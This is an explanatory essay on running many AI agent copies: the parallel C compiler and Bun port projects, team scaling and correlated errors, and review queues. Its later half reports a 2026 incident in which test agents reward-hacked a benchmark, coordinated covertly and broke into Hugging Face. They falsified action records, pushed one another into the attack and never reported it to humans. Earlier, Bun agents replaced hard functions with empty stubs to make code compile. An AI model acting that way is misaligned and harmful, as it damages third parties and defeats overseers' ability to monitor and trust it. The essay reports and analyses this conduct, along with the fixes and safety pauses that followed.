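| Assumption | Instances | Watts per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips work as efficiently as in training | 2.9 million | 70 |
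| Chips work as efficiently as DeepSeek's | 1 million | 200 |
| Every agent has 100,000 tokens in memory | 700,000 | 290 |
| Each instance needs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second | 58,000 | 3,500 |

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The agents in the third row use more than 14 times as much but write about 13 times as fast as a person speaks, so they use about the same energy per word. This comparison favours the agents, because a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning on the same 20 watts.

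Other published estimates vary widely. In a 2023 interview, Tom Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second each, and that the chips used to train GPT-4's successor could run about 3 million copies of it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a fictional company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which are assumed to do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold. Yet in the scenario the company's research speeds up only about fourfold, because experiments still need computing time and each extra programmer adds less than the last.

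### A C compiler built by sixteen agents

Real projects have used far fewer copies. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes one of the best-known. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch, without internet access. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a chip.

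The agents had no manager. Each ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same one, the software forced the second to choose another. Each new session began with an empty context window, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of chips, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Carlini thought writing it himself would have cost far more.

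The agents' compiler was not good enough to replace an ordinary one. Even at its best setting, it produced slower programs than GCC, the standard free compiler, produces with all optimisations turned off. One part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it used GCC for that part. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed.

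The project described in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) still involved a good deal of human work. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he collected test suites, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He also had to limit what the tests printed, because long output filled the agents' context windows.

Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents began compiling Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. Linux was a single large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler do the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. This let different agents look for different bugs, but it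 depended on GCC, a compiler that already worked.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and thought design and stewardship would matter more as AI takes over writing code.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. It was written mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days that May. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

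Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The work then ran as about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one instance of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 instances ran at once.

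At first the agents interfered with one another's work. Within two minutes, one set aside everyone's unsaved changes and another discarded work, so Sumner banned the commands they had used. Later, when he asked them to make every part of the program compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

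The first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked. The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Those tests were written in a third language, so they also worked on the Rust version. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

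The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The new version as a whole fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which suggests the port was already in wide use.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. If all 64 agents had run for the whole 11 days, their combined running time would have been nearly 17,000 hours. The real total was lower, because 64 was the peak, but the comparison is still a reason not to count each copy as one employee, let alone 15. Two of the four instances in each loop only checked, and all four sometimes had to wait for the computer.

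Token use also provides a check on the estimate of how many copies could run. Agents read much more than they write, and reading new text also takes computing power. Over 11 days, 64 agents each wrote an average of about 11 tokens a second and read 97 new ones. Ignoring memory limits, the example cluster could process enough tokens for about 1.3 million such agents.

### Work that cannot be divided

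Both projects suited parallel work unusually well. The port had a finished program to copy, hundreds of separate files and a test for nearly everything. Extra agents can't shorten the part of a job that has to be done in sequence, a limit described by Amdahl's law. A faster model could shorten that part, but not the time spent waiting for a delivery, a laboratory experiment or a manager's approval.

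The law assumes that coordination costs nothing. Suppose that a project would take one agent 10,000 hours, that 1,000 of those hours are sequential, and that each agent on the team adds one hour of coordination. With *n* agents, the project takes

1,000 + 9,000/*n* + *n* hours

The total time is shortest with about 95 agents, at about 1,190 hours. A team of 1,000 agents would need about 2,009 hours, because it would spend as long on coordination as on the sequential work. The software engineer Fred Brooks described the same problem in human teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), arguing that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

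Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for this effect in AI agents by having teams of 1 to 32 build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size, even though the task stayed the same. The per-agent figure also leaves out the quality of the result, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

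Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured success directly. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. The last two columns show how much higher or lower a team's success rate was than a single agent's:

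| Task | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| System administration and other typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide. An agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks in place and crafts the wall. When one centralised team split up this task, only the agent that crafted the wall did necessary work. Another agent researched the recipe, and a third checked supplies that every agent could already see.

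Teams of agents rarely helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A better model can therefore make a team less useful, because it leaves fewer failures for other agents to correct.

The structure of the team affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, where a coordinator stopped many errors from spreading, amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Across all the tasks, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time. Centralised teams failed 54 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 53 per cent.

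The experiment gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computing for its own reasoning. A company with millions of spare instances would not have to divide its budget this way, so adding agents could help it more than these results suggest. The largest teams had nine agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are therefore better evidence about which tasks to divide among agents than about what a thousand newer agents could do.

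### Why 1,000 copies are not 1,000 opinions

Copies can also work on the same question and vote, as they did in the million-step puzzle. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If *N* voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. A correlation of 0 means that one copy's mistake says nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, a thousand copies are worth about 1.9 independent votes, and at 0.97 barely more than one.

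Voting can still work if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose 40 per cent of the copies choose the right answer and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones. The right answer wins with 40 per cent of the votes against 10 per cent for each wrong one, but it would lose if all the mistaken copies chose the same wrong answer.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

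Panels of models have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. At the same average correlation, adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

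In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right.

Correlated errors matter less when each copy has its own part of a job, since 1,000 agents can translate 1,000 files without agreeing on anything. A shared misunderstanding can still affect many of those files. Most of the faults in the Bun port came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a safety check, which always runs in Zig but is left out of the finished program in Rust. The instance that wrote the code and the two that reviewed it had the same weights, and none of them caught the mistake. The reviewers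 did catch many other bugs, so a fresh context and an instruction to find fault can make a copy a useful critic. Copies can also join in one another's misconduct, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The queue for human review

Even if the agents check one another, somebody has to decide whether to use their work. At its peak, the Bun port produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, keeping up with that peak would have taken 195 reviewers. One person would have needed about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to read the roughly one million lines the port added.

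Sumner read a lot of the code, but not all. He mainly checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, and relied on the tests for the rest. This is a reasonable way to supervise a translation, where the old program defines the right behaviour. For a new product, someone must first decide what the right behaviour is, and the tests may leave out whatever nobody thought of. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves.

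In ordinary companies, work can pile up with far fewer agents. Suppose that 100 agents each submit four code changes a day and five employees can each review 20. After 20 working days, 6,000 changes are waiting, which would take the reviewers another 60 working days to clear. Adding agents would only lengthen the queue. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98 per cent more changes, but that reviews took 91 per cent longer.

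People outside a project can create the same problem. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security bugs. This came after AI had made it easy to send in plausible but worthless reports, each of which a volunteer still had to read.

Automatic filters can shorten the queue when a computer can recognise a failure. Since the port, Sumner's team has run a program day and night that feeds unusual input to the parts of Bun that interpret files. The program passes any bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix and writes a test that reproduces the bug. After 100 billion runs, this had produced about 15 proposed changes for people to review.

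## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to or offered them anything for it. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that it succeeded.

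According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure their capabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI without payment, but they covered only questions agreed with the company, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

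### From an impossible task to a break-in

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that other agents could see what it wrote in an internal system, and it asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

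The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed a scoring program would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold useful information about it. They got into its servers on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many of them stopped running at the same moment that night, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

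The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Some then broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alarm on 19 July and led the company to discover what the agents had done. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they had.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were trying to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main goal for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main goal for about 30.

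These figures are approximate because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Cheating for a score

Reward hacking is earning a measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known early case, designers wanted a program to win races in a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points. While learning to play, the program went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

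Impossible tasks make this problem worse. Suppose a correct result earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Honest work on an impossible task always earns zero, so even cheating with a one per cent chance of success earns more on average. If agents got half a point for correctly reporting that a task was broken, cheating would earn more on average only if it worked more than half the time. The scorer would then have to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or agents would give up on anything difficult.

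Training can turn an occasional cheat into a habit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original and received a high reward.

The agents' cheating was worse because they didn't tire. Those most responsible for the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning, and some ran for days. A person who had spent that long on an impossible puzzle would probably have given up.

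Reward hacking doesn't fit any of the three senses of corruption. It comes closest to abuse of trust, since the agents misused access that OpenAI had given them. But abuse of trust requires improper gain for someone, and a higher test score wouldn't have made anyone richer. The agents also weren't consistently selfish. Some that were running out of time gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments whose results could help only other agents.

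The agents' aim came from how OpenAI had trained and tested them, not from subversion by an outsider, although they later led one another astray. The behaviour did not depend on a faulty chip or a damaged file, so data corruption was not the cause. A system trained to get high scores has an incentive to get them by cheating, known as reward hacking, even if nobody can bribe it. People who call machines incorruptible because they have no use for money overlook this.

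In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of an agent's actions, though all the falsifications investigators found were small tests. Their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

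### How misconduct spread between copies

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of Sol. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes even when they work separately, but these agents also influenced one another. About 20 per cent of those on the board were working on the attack before one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours more than 90 per cent were.

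Some agents treated other agents' behaviour as permission. One admitted that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation.

A few agents acted as managers. While one was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It also had others recruit agents for the experiments that could ruin the recruits' own results. One recruit wanted to delay, but gave in after another agent told it that the experiment would help hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment.

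OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work in teams. The agents had learned to cooperate but not to check who was entitled to give them orders. Machines that carry out a person's dishonest orders have a similar weakness, but here the orders came from other machines.

None of the agents reported the attack to a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. If 1,200 people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting such an attack and decided independently, the chance that nobody would report it would be about 1 in 170,000 (0.99¹²⁰⁰). A conspiracy of AI copies may not carry the risk of a leak that a large human conspiracy always does.

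OpenAI's staff had missed earlier chances to intervene. One team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

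### Why some 500 agents did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but few are known to have refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, so only about 50 stayed out. Wijk and colleagues do not explain why the other 450 or so did not take part. Agents started and stopped at different times between 8 and 13 July, so many had probably finished before the attack or arrived after most of it was over.

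The investigators found one agent that clearly refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Ethical objections more often led agents to change a tactic than to stop taking part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first obeyed, but both continued the attack. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

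Instances that share the same weights won't necessarily all misbehave, because each works from its own text. But a few refusals among hundreds of participants did not stop the attack.

### Whether one correction can reach every copy

Shared weights also make misconduct easier to correct. An employer with 700 dishonest employees would have to investigate, retrain or dismiss them one by one. OpenAI was able to disable every copy of the research model at once by locking away its weights. If further training makes a model more honest, every instance running on the new weights benefits.

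Some corrections do not require retraining the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. OpenAI also calculated that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

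These are OpenAI's own results, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large number of agents. If half of a group of 10,000 would misbehave without the usual instructions, about 50 still would with the instructions in place. Even one could matter, since a single request for help started the message board.

A correction also has to address the cause of the behaviour. Agents had used an earlier message board for weeks before OpenAI unintentionally erased it in early July while repairing the system that held it. New agents began running on 7 July and were communicating by the next day. The tendency to seek out other agents was probably already in their weights, so they did not need to remember the old board. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had increased during the research model's training.

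OpenAI has to train each new model to avoid this behaviour, because changing one model's weights does not correct a model with different weights. Locking away the research model did not correct Sol. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting broken tasks and trains them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. According to The Decoder, METR had asked before the investigation whether a developer's fixes would reliably address the root causes of such behaviour. The investigators could not answer that because the agreed questions did not cover it.

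### The safety pauses

A hospital can suspend one nurse and keep the ward open, but a developer that suspects a fault in a model's weights may have to stop every copy, because they may all have the same fault. Spare chips and extra copies don't help in that case.

On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing work on its most advanced models and moving resources to safety. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

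The second pause began on about 20 September, after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

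During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

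OpenAI paused training and internal use for eleven days, or 264 hours, nearly 19 times as long as Claude's website and apps were down in the 90 days or so to late August. The two figures measure different things, since ChatGPT remained available during the pause. But for the most advanced models, safety decisions can interrupt work for much longer than outages do.

By December, both of OpenAI's pauses had ended. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the company was offering Astra to more developers and businesses, but does not mention GPT-6.1 Astra.

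On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, too, would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.
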